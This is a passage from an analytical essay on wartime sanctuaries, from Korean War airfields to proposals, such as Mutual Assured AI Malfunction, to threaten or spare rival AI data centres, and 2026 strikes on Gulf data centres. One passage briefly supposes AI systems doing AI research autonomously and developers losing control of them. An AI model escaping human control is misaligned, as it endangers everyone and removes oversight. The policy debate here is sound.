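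Writers who stress reciprocity have run into the same problem. Cheema, in *The Modern Limited War and the Institution of War Sanctuary*, argues that sanctuaries are useful only if all the belligerents scrupulously observe them. Yet Cheema explains Manchuria's safety after China entered the war by saying that Washington had never aimed to attack China and that Moscow could not have ignored an attack on its ally. Neither reason involves the safety of Pusan. Following the strategist Bernard Brodie, Cheema says a state may grant a sanctuary to induce the enemy to make a comparable gesture or to avoid provoking the enemy's powerful ally. Either motive would have led Washington to give the order it gave in Korea.

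Defenders of Schelling can answer that a government's "own" interests often depend on what it expects the enemy to do. A lone strike may be worth only 2 because leaders expect retaliation, in which case that value already includes the enemy's threat. A better test is whether a government would still have held back after the enemy had abandoned its restraint. Washington probably would not have, since it had prepared to bomb Manchuria if large air attacks came from there. There is no comparable evidence for Beijing or Moscow, so reciprocity may have restrained one side much more than the other.

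A tacit bargain that existed mainly in the minds of American officials could have protected Chinese airfields. They thought Stalin might answer a raid on Antung by attacking Japan or the supply ships, and this belief could restrain them even if he never intended to do so. If Stalin would have spared Japan whatever happened, Washington could have bombed Antung without losing its own sanctuary, but American leaders did not know what he would do.

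Schelling's supporters also reply that fear of a world war explains why Washington was cautious, but does not by itself explain why the Americans stopped at the Yalu. The State Department had suggested a limit well to the south, and MacArthur later wanted to hit bases well to the north. The river was the most obvious line between those proposals.

This supports the theory of focal points more than the theory of a bargain. Even a government that wants to restrain only its own pilots needs a line that they can see from the air and commanders can enforce. Washington could have chosen the Yalu for that reason without caring whether Beijing recognised it. Schelling's account is therefore convincing about the form that durable limits take, but it has not been shown to explain why both sides in Korea observed them.

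### Five conditions for mutual sparing

The Korean record and the repeated game suggest five conditions under which two enemies could spare each other's sanctuaries by reciprocity. A side with strong reasons of its own for restraint may hold back even without these conditions. The table shows how changes to the basic game alter the weight a side must put on the next period.

| Change to the basic game | Lowest weight at which sparing holds |
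|---|---|
| None | 1/3 |
| The rival notices a breach one period late | About 0.58 |
| Mutual striking is worth 2.5 to this side instead of 1 | 2/3 |
| In each period there is an even chance that an accident ends restraint | 2/3 |
| A lone strike is worth 10 instead of 4 | 7/9 |

Both sides must be able to recognise the boundary around what they are supposed to spare. The arithmetic applies only if "strike" and "spare" mean the same thing to both players. In Korea, a river and a frontier marked the boundary.

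**Comparable exposure.** Each side needs something valuable within the other's reach. If mutual striking would do one side little harm, that side has less reason to fear retaliation, so it must place more weight on the future for restraint to be worthwhile. If it would do just as well under mutual striking as under mutual sparing, no weight on the future is enough. The sanctuaries do not have to be alike. The UN Command depended on a few crowded airfields and ports, while the Communist air forces depended on a cluster of bases in Manchuria.

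Reciprocity requires the rival government to see a breach. If it needs an extra period to discover an attack or identify the attacker, the attacker collects the higher payoff twice before punishment begins. Bombing raids on an airfield are hard to hide. But if a breach also becomes public, the government may find it harder to respond with moderation, as Carson argues about the Soviet pilots in Korea.

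A government can offer restraint only if it controls its own forces and allies, because a pilot or partner could otherwise end it. In the repeated game, the weight each side gives the future has to be multiplied by the chance that restraint will survive to the next period. In Korea, Washington kept the decision to bomb Manchuria for itself, and China and the Soviet Union refused Kim Il Sung the raids he wanted. Governments can also make restraint more likely to survive by treating a small violation as an accident, as both sides in Korea usually did, though an enemy may then test how much it can get away with.

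Mutual restraint depends on neither side being able to gain decisively by striking first. The gain from a surprise attack that would win the war, or destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, can outweigh years of mutual benefit. The crowded airfields in South Korea made this condition fragile, as Clark's request of February 1953 showed. This vulnerability can encourage restraint while both sides feel secure, but destroy it when one side expects an attack.

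The choice of weapons affects several of these conditions. In a book that Cheema quotes, Halperin judged nuclear war "considerably more likely to explode" than conventional war. One nuclear bomb can do decisive damage, and leaders who had just been hit by one would have little time to decide whether the enemy still recognised any limit. So the conditions might hold for conventional raids on an air base but fail for atomic raids on the same base.

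### Supply bases in NATO countries since 2022

Russia's war against Ukraine is a recent comparison. After the invasion of February 2022, NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons through bases on their own territory, and an airport near Rzeszów in south-eastern Poland became the main hub. On 12 March 2022 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the arms convoys legitimate targets. The next day Russian missiles hit a training centre at Yavoriv in Ukraine, only about 25 kilometres from Poland. Russia went on to bomb depots and railways inside Ukraine, but up to the end of 2025 it had not openly bombed a supply base in a NATO country.

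Three conditions favoured Russian restraint. The boundary was as clear as the Yalu, since it was both a national border and the edge of NATO. A missile attack would have been highly visible. It would also have brought Russia no decisive gain, because NATO could have sent supplies by other routes and might have entered the war.

The two sides' exposure was less comparable. Ukraine attacked bases and refineries inside Russia, but NATO's own forces did not. Washington's control over Ukraine was also incomplete. It at first forbade Ukraine to fire American missiles into Russia, but could not stop it from using Ukrainian-built drones.

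In 2024 Washington relaxed its ban on Ukraine using American weapons to strike inside Russia, which provides a rough test of reciprocity. That November, after Ukraine fired longer-range American missiles into Russia, Russia fired a new ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and Vladimir Putin claimed a right to strike military sites in the countries that supplied such weapons. If Russia had been sparing NATO bases only in return for Western restraint, it now had a reason to attack them. It did not, which suggests that fear of war with NATO mattered more than reciprocity, much as fear of war with the United States probably mattered more to Stalin.

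Russia's restraint did not extend to every kind of attack. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a railway between Warsaw and Lublin that carried supplies towards Ukraine, and the Polish government blamed Russian intelligence. Two months earlier, about 20 Russian drones had entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft had shot some of them down. Moscow denied meaning to hit Poland. Deniable sabotage and ambiguous incursions let Russia put pressure on the supply route without openly abandoning the limit. They also made it harder for NATO governments to decide whether a breach had occurred and who was responsible.

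## Proposals to threaten or to spare rival AI data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known plan for dealing with a rival's AI data centres, includes deniable sabotage like the railway explosion that Poland blamed on Russia. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published it in March 2025. They expected great powers to threaten each other's most advanced AI projects and wanted to use those threats for deterrence. Their critics include researchers who think leaving the sites alone would be safer.

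### Why data centres entered the debate

Developers train the strongest AI models in a few very large data centres. A conventional data centre uses about as much power as 15,000 to 20,000 American homes, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. A training cluster can contain more than 100,000 graphics processors, and a training run may need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city.

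Sites of this size are hard to hide or protect. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that companies prepared them for hackers and natural disasters but not for military attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the buildings are so large and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. The chips cost billions of dollars, and a powerful state could block the supply of new ones for months or years.

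A state might attack a rival's data centres to stop them from producing superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months might then become permanent. The developer might also lose control of its systems, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies.

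Other writers doubt that the winner would gain so much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, could completely dominate the losers. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) points out in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and power, which might prove unworkable. But a government might attack because it believed, rightly or wrongly, that AGI would bring a decisive advantage. In 1950 the US government acted on its fear of a world war even though the CIA thought that bombing Manchuria would probably not start one.

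### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build dominant AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

The threat rises in steps, which the proposal calls an escalation ladder. States begin by spying on each other's projects. They can then turn to covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run so that the failure looks like an accident. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants come next. The last resort is a kinetic strike, an attack with bombs or missiles. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes such a strike as aimed at the computers or their energy supply.

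Hendrycks and Khoja think this would steady relations because they expect states to sabotage each other in any case. If each state explains in advance what would provoke it and starts with mild measures, its rival has time to change course. Agreed inspections would reduce the danger of an attack based on a false alarm. MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to a more stable system based on verification.

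Despite its name, MAIM works by prevention rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attacker acts first to prevent a future danger. They argue that the threat can therefore deter even if nobody can identify the attacker.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the safety of AI sites would depend on their owners' behaviour, much as Manchuria's did in 1951, when Washington threatened to bomb it if large air attacks came from there. But the United States spared the Manchurian airfield at Antung even while MiGs flew from it to attack American aircraft, whereas under MAIM a data centre could lose its safety because of the research inside it, even if its owner had attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this by arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself be an act of war. They concede that few people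 yet see building superintelligence that way, but expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger.

### The sites that MAIM would spare

The proposal includes a sanctuary, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted states to leave alone data centres that only run AI services for consumers. They also advised building the largest sites far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would not endanger city residents.

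The threat of sabotage is unlikely to work unless rivals spare the sites that run ordinary AI services. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as it would through sabotage, so it has little reason to halt. Suppose success is worth 10 to a government, sabotage would stop four attempts in five, and the government gets nothing if sabotage succeeds. Racing is then worth 2 on average. The government should race if stopping is worth nothing, but stop if doing so lets it keep ordinary AI services worth 3. If it sees an even chance that rivals will destroy those services anyway, stopping is worth only 1.5, and racing is better again.

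Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to Rehman depends partly on this difference. They want to tie the threat to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, so that a rival has a reason to choose safer ones. For this to work, the rival has to believe that choosing safer methods will protect its data centres.

An outsider probably could not tell a consumer site from a frontier project, meaning one that is trying to build the most advanced AI. Satellites can show a building's size, power lines and cooling equipment. The Modern War Institute estimates that serving users takes about half the power of a training facility, but a large consumer site could still use more than a small training site. The two kinds of work can run on many of the same chips, and an operator can switch between them without changing anything visible from above. Patterns of power use may help, because chips in a training run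 work in step while customers' demand rises and falls during the day, but an operator could probably disguise these patterns.

A recursion would be even harder to distinguish from ordinary commercial use, because a company that set thousands of AI systems to work on AI research would be running finished models, much as it does for customers. The activity that MAIM is mainly meant to prevent could therefore take place in a building that looked like a consumer site, whereas observers in October 1950 could at least count the fighters on Antung's airfield.

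Civilian and military work also often share data centres, according to UNIDIR, which asks whether the duty to protect civilians might require governments to separate the two physically. Separation would make a consumer exemption easier to apply, but would make it harder for companies to move work to idle chips.

Distance from a city is much easier to check, since anyone can measure it on a map. But it protects only people near the site, and a hospital that relied on a remote data centre would still lose service if the centre were struck. Distance might even make a strike more tempting, because a government could more easily justify an attack that killed few people.

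Inspectors inside a building could learn much more than satellites can detect. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections and technical checks on where chips are. A state would have to accept these checks in the buildings whose secrets it most wanted to keep, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to agree only under the pressure of deterrence.

### Unclear lines and poor visibility

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that AI development has no red line as obvious as the one in nuclear deterrence, where a government knows what counts as a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the MAIM proposal as written does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a believable threat to punish whoever crosses it.

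Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a red line, and that deterrence does not need a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as loose as "AGI" would not work, but think continuing talks could make a vague line more precise.

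This defends the threat better than it defends the promise to spare ordinary sites. Uncertainty may make a developer more cautious, which suits the state making the threat. But it also means the developer cannot know which activities are safe. American departments disagreed in 1950 about whether Rashin was "well clear" of the Soviet border, although they could all measure the distance. The step from AI-assisted research to autonomous research would be harder to locate, because a company could remove people from one task at a time.

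David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections have it taking months or years. If it proved faster, they would set the red line earlier and use inspections to support it.

A rival also has to know what is happening. The AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) mainly argues that the MAIM proposal understates how hard reliable observation is. Stokes likewise warns that AGI might emerge gradually or without outsiders seeing it.

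Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judge that a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if states could both see into each other's projects and disrupt them. They think both are probably possible while training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to watch the project and interfere.

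Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and would push states towards early attacks even without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM depends more on good intelligence than a policy of leaving sites alone does. A government that has ruled out an attack can misjudge its rival's progress without starting a war. When Clark asked in 1953 to strike Manchuria first, Eisenhower had doubts about advance warning, and those doubts apply to MAIM too.

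### Whether an attack would succeed, and what might follow

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack.

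Mazarr and the defenders of MAIM seem to have different targets in mind. An attacker might have to hit hundreds of places to cripple a country's whole AI industry, but disabling one site, or its power supply, could interrupt a training run. A developer that expected such an attack could spread its work over many sites or harden them. Hendrycks and Khoja would count that as a partial success, because it would take money and effort away from research.

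They would also treat hardening as evidence of hostile intent if a state had refused inspections and ignored milder warnings. This is risky because a company has good reasons to protect its models from thieves as well as foreign governments, and a rival could mistake ordinary security for preparation to win the race.

The most serious objection is the risk of nuclear war. Stokes's report of August 2026 recommended that Washington rehearse when and how it might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins 2026) quotes a line that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He was less confident about bombing, and acknowledged that such options could lead to full-scale war, according to *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), on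 the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it extremely reckless to risk war between two nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI.

The same article describes a response from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times. On 5 September he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He proposed hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States, and described nuclear forces as China's final card. He presented this as a way to prevent war by making the consequences of an attack clear.

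Hu holds no government post, so his article is not evidence of Chinese policy. But it shows how reciprocity could enter the public debate. His threat makes the safety of American data centres depend partly on the safety of Chinese ones. It also goes well beyond a matching response, so an American strike meant to stop one project could endanger American cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates the danger of war. They hope that a state would give way during the early, milder forms of sabotage. That hope depends on each side interpreting the attacks correctly. A government that discovers sabotage in its most important AI project may fear that bombs will follow, and hurry to finish the project or strike first.

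### The case for leaving the sites alone

Mazarr prefers a policy of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller develop the idea of resilience in their RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and prepare to counter the military uses of a rival's AI, rather than try to win or slow the AI race.

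In the simple game of striking and sparing, resilience reduces what an attacker gains from a lone strike. If the gain is small enough, the attacker may hold back without any bargain. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on frontier projects remaining vulnerable. Measures that keep hospitals and businesses from losing their AI services could also protect a bid for dominance.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, used game theory to study the race between the United States and China. In the basic version, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game made the competition worse, whereas repetition could sustain restraint in the simple sanctuary game. A plausible reason is that a side that expects to win outright need not fear later punishment. Root found better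 prospects for cooperation after adding dangers shared by both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

Reassuring rivals can also reduce their motive to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that preventive war is especially likely if the leading state cannot credibly commit itself not to use AGI to dominate others. Rivals might not believe such a commitment. Hendrycks and Khoja think that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. China likewise did not believe the public assurance that Truman gave it in November 1950.

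A formal treaty would rely less on trust. *Superintelligence Strategy*'s critics at MIRI favour building the means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would cap the computation used in a training run, track AI chips and verify how they are used, while allowing current, safe uses of AI to continue. A government would then have less reason to attack its rival's ordinary data centres, because inspectors could show that nobody was using them for forbidden work.

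A pledge not to attack each other's data centres would be a much smaller step, and no government appears to have offered one. Barnett and Scher list "mechanisms for credible non-aggression" among the open questions about how rivals could move from threats of sabotage to an agreement. The closest existing rule is a voluntary norm against cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Experts from 20 governments, including the United States and China, agreed on it at the United Nations in 2015, but it does not cover bombing. After drones struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, UNIDIR suggested that a new UN forum on digital security could discuss how to protect infrastructure with both civilian and military uses.

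### The India–Pakistan agreement of 1988

India and Pakistan already have an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. The two countries signed the agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in 1991. Every 1 January, each government sends the other a list of its installations with their latitude and longitude.

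The agreement provides an explicit promise and a list of places, so neither government has to infer from months without a raid that the other has decided to spare a reactor. They do not need a landmark like the Yalu, because coordinates can identify a single building anywhere in the country. But the Yalu boundary protected everything on the Chinese side, including bases that the Americans had not found. A list is less useful for a secret site, since naming it would reveal it and leaving it out would weaken its protection. The agreement provides for no inspections, and after the first exchange of lists in 1992 each side reportedly suspected the other of omitting a facility.

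India and Pakistan continued to exchange lists after the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. This shows that enemies can maintain a limited agreement through serious crises, but it does not prove that the agreement kept the reactors safe. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack on a reactor could spread radiation across the border, so they might have spared each other's reactors without an agreement.

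A similar list of the largest AI data centres would be easy to compile, because those sites are hard to hide. Governments would have less reason to spare the listed sites, because destroying a data centre would not spread fallout over the attacker's own territory. A government that feared its rival's AI might also expect to gain more from bombing a data centre than from bombing a reactor.

The two governments would also have to decide which sites to list. The 1988 agreement covers power reactors as well as enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can make material for bombs, so India and Pakistan do not have to agree on whether an installation is civilian or military. If rivals protected every large AI data centre in the same way, they would give up the threat that MAIM depends on, but if they protected only consumer sites, they would need a way to check what the computers inside were doing.

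## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres and the comparison with Korea

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, no government had promised to spare a rival's data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS site damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published that month, calls the attacks unprecedented and perhaps the first by a warring state on commercial data centres.

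### The first strikes and Iran's reasons

AWS told customers that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites, as Chan (2026) reported in *Iran's revenge*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires did more damage. The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and people in the Emirates lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps. AWS can usually cover for the loss of one building by moving its work to others nearby, but Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several in one area could leave too little capacity. AWS advised customers to move their work out of the Emirates and Bahrain.

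Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to "identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American armed forces use AWS, among other things to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work, but no public evidence connects these three sites to any army. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that an AWS spokesperson did not directly answer a question about American military work there. Sean Gorman, an air force contractor, told the outlet that AWS keeps its classified and sensitive government work inside the United States.

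In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, say it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli armed forces used the data centres. They suggest that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, warn companies that support the American military, and make ordinary people feel the war. Dennis Murphy, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, suggests in Asia Times (2026) that Iran may have hit the data centres simply because they were easy targets. They are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, and Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the Emirates, some of which also hit airports and hotels.

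Iran's later conduct makes it less likely that the data centres were hit by chance. About ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, published a list of some 30 sites it called "enemy technology infrastructure". According to *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (Desmarais, 2026), the list included offices and data centres of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American companies in the Emirates, Israel and elsewhere. Tasnim chose most of the sites because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services, and four because they allegedly served "military entities".

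The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike in Tehran on 11 March hit the data centre of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. An Iranian news agency described the target as an administrative building linked to the bank, according to Cyprus Mail's *Iran issues warning after Bank Sepah strike threatens regional banks* (2026). An apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank the day before the strike. An Iranian military spokesman said the enemy was "forcing our hand" to attack American and Israeli economic targets in the region. Iran had already begun such attacks at least ten days earlier, when it hit Amazon.

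### Later strikes and the state of the war in December

On 31 March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as targets, accusing American technology and AI companies of helping to find and track the Iranians whom the United States and Israel were assassinating (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, 2026). Two days later, the Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai denied the Oracle strike, while Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a partner of Amazon Web Services (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*). The Financial Times reported that the attack had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain (cited in Pattanaik, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports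 say*, 2026).

On 6 April an air strike destroyed servers and decades of research data at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university's president blamed the United States and Israel in an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). The computing centre supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), and Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at universities. A Sharif economist told reporters that the university was "a purely academic institution" (Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). But the United States, the European Union and Britain had imposed sanctions on it over alleged links to Iran's military and nuclear work (The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*, 2026).

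Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June that was meant to end the war, but kept attacking each other. On 21 July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Iran's Revolutionary Guards called this retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack. AWS's public status page did not show which account was true, because it had listed the Bahrain region as disrupted since 1 March, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). By August the two countries had attacked at least five data centres between them, according to a CNN article republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become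 sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

The March strikes did lasting damage. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones, each a separate cluster of buildings, and its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. However, Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

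It is less clear whether Iran also damaged the Gulf's plans for AI. Soliman argued in May that Iran meant the strikes to create hesitation about those plans and had failed (*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, 2026). But Hindustan Times reported that in September OpenAI still had not signed a lease at a huge complex planned in Abu Dhabi, where it was to be the first tenant (*The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). The Emirates were also considering underground data centres (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*).

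Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November (Al-Monitor, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026). In early December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026).

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. A data centre becomes a military objective if, through its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would give the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but according to Just Security, the same rules bind them as customary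 law.

Whether a data centre meets the first condition depends on its present military use and its planned future use. It would meet it if it stored military intelligence, supported the planning of operations or ran military AI. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon is not enough, because the building itself must serve the military. Nor does a building qualify because it trained a military model before the war, if it has had no military use since. A government that bombed a rival's laboratory because its research might one day produce a dangerous weapon would have difficulty meeting the legal test, since the military advantage of an attack must be more than speculative. If the two countries were at peace, the government would also have to justify starting a war, which is a separate legal question.

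On the prevailing view, an attacker must decide before it strikes whether a site is a military target, and must treat the site as civilian if it is unsure. If Iran really struck the Amazon sites to find out what role they played, it broke this rule. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no army used the sites or was almost certain to use them. Otherwise, the available facts are not enough to judge whether the strikes were lawful.

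A harder case is a building where an army rents a tenth of the servers, and banks and hospitals use the rest. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective, and that an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside when it weighs the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it, and must use a more precise method if it can, such as hacking only the military servers. On both views, the attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example at a hospital that loses its records. Nor does either view require it to count inconvenience, such as customers being unable to check their bank balances.

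Backup copies make it harder to judge whether an attack is lawful. If the army's data are also stored in three other places, destroying one building brings little military advantage, so less civilian harm is enough to make the attack unlawful. The attacker will seldom know whether such copies exist. RUSI points out that the big cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where they keep each client's work, and can move that work between countries almost without interruption.

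Governments can reduce the danger to civilians by keeping military work in separate buildings. South Korea has a data centre for its defence ministry alone, so North Korea's attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Amazon makes self-contained data-centre modules for the American military. But some armed forces, including Israel's, say that commercial clouds give them abilities they could not get from government data centres.

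### Sparing by territory and sparing by type

This law protects a building according to its use, but the sanctuaries in Korea depended on location. In 1951, UN aircraft repeatedly bombed the new airfields in North Korea but spared the one at Antung, in China, which was far more useful to the enemy. Just Security and RUSI do not mention the Korean War, so the comparison is an inference from the two records.

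The Sui-ho power station was probably the Korean target most like a data centre, because it was expensive, hard to replace and useful to civilians and soldiers in two countries. The United States bombed it because it stood on the Korean bank of the Yalu. Similarly, an American data centre in Abu Dhabi stands in a country that Iran was already attacking, although its owner and many of its users are elsewhere.

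The Gulf strikes are therefore strong evidence against the idea that warring states would spare data centres as a type of building, as armies are supposed to spare hospitals. Iran hit data centres on the second day of the war, and its enemies hit at least one in Tehran within six weeks. If Murphy is right that the first hits were opportunistic, that would also count against an exemption, since it would mean Iran did not think data centres deserved special care.

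The war provides much less evidence about sites in a great power's homeland, which correspond to Manchuria or Japan. Iran did not bomb data centres in Virginia or Texas, but its drones could not reach them, just as China had no bombers close enough to attack Pusan in early 1951. The strikes in Tehran do not show whether homeland sites would be spared either. Tehran was in the same position as Pyongyang, since American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing targets across Iran, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

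| Data centres | Nearest place in the Korean War | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran | Pyongyang | Attacked in March and April |
| American-owned, in the Gulf | Sui-ho, and in some ways Japan | Attacked repeatedly from 1 March |
| In the United States | Pusan in early 1951, as far as Iran is concerned | Untouched, but out of Iran's reach |
| In China | Manchuria | None, since China was not at war |

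The Gulf states also resembled Japan in 1950, which weakens the comparison with Sui-ho. Both were rear areas with American bases, outside the country where the main fighting took place. Communist forces never attacked Japan, but Iran fired on the Gulf states as soon as the war began. Stalin had an undamaged country to protect, and he avoided anything that might bring open war with the United States. Iran was already in such a war, and the opening strikes had killed its supreme leader. It had no sanctuary left that restraint in the Gulf could have preserved. Being outside Korea would not have protected Japan from an enemy in Iran's position.

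Iran presented several of its strikes as retaliation, for the killing of Iranians in the spring and for Darkhovin in July, but it was not offering to spare data centres if its own were spared. In April the Guards warned that American companies would be punished "much more severely" if attacks on Iran continued. To meet that condition, the United States would have had to stop the war, not just spare Iranian computers.

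### The border between the United States and China

The United States and China could refrain from attacking each other's data centres without a bargain, chiefly because they fear nuclear war. The five conditions drawn from Korea and the repeated game concern only whether the two countries could also spare each other's sites through reciprocity.

Rivals would find it easiest to agree on a national border as the limit, because it is on every map and a pilot can respect it without knowing what the computers on the other side are doing. This avoids the problem RUSI describes, that no attacker can tell which commercial sites do military work. It would also protect the projects that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want to threaten with sabotage.

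However, the border could protect data centres only if it protected other targets too. In a war over Taiwan, Chinese missiles and aircraft would attack American ships from bases on the mainland, and American commanders would want to bomb those bases, as MacArthur wanted to bomb Manchuria. China would have similar reasons to attack Guam, an American territory with major air and naval bases. If either government gave way, it would be allowing some attacks on the other's homeland. Inland data centres would then be safe only if the attacker distinguished between types of target, and that distinction failed in the Gulf. The border would not protect Taiwan's own data centres, because China claims the island and the fighting would take place there.

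### Sites in third countries

Data centres abroad would be easier to attack than those at home, and the attacker would run less risk of nuclear retaliation. The Chinese editor Hu Xijin proposed some data centres in the Asia-Pacific as targets for retaliation. American companies have built heavily in the Gulf, where Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a smaller but growing presence.

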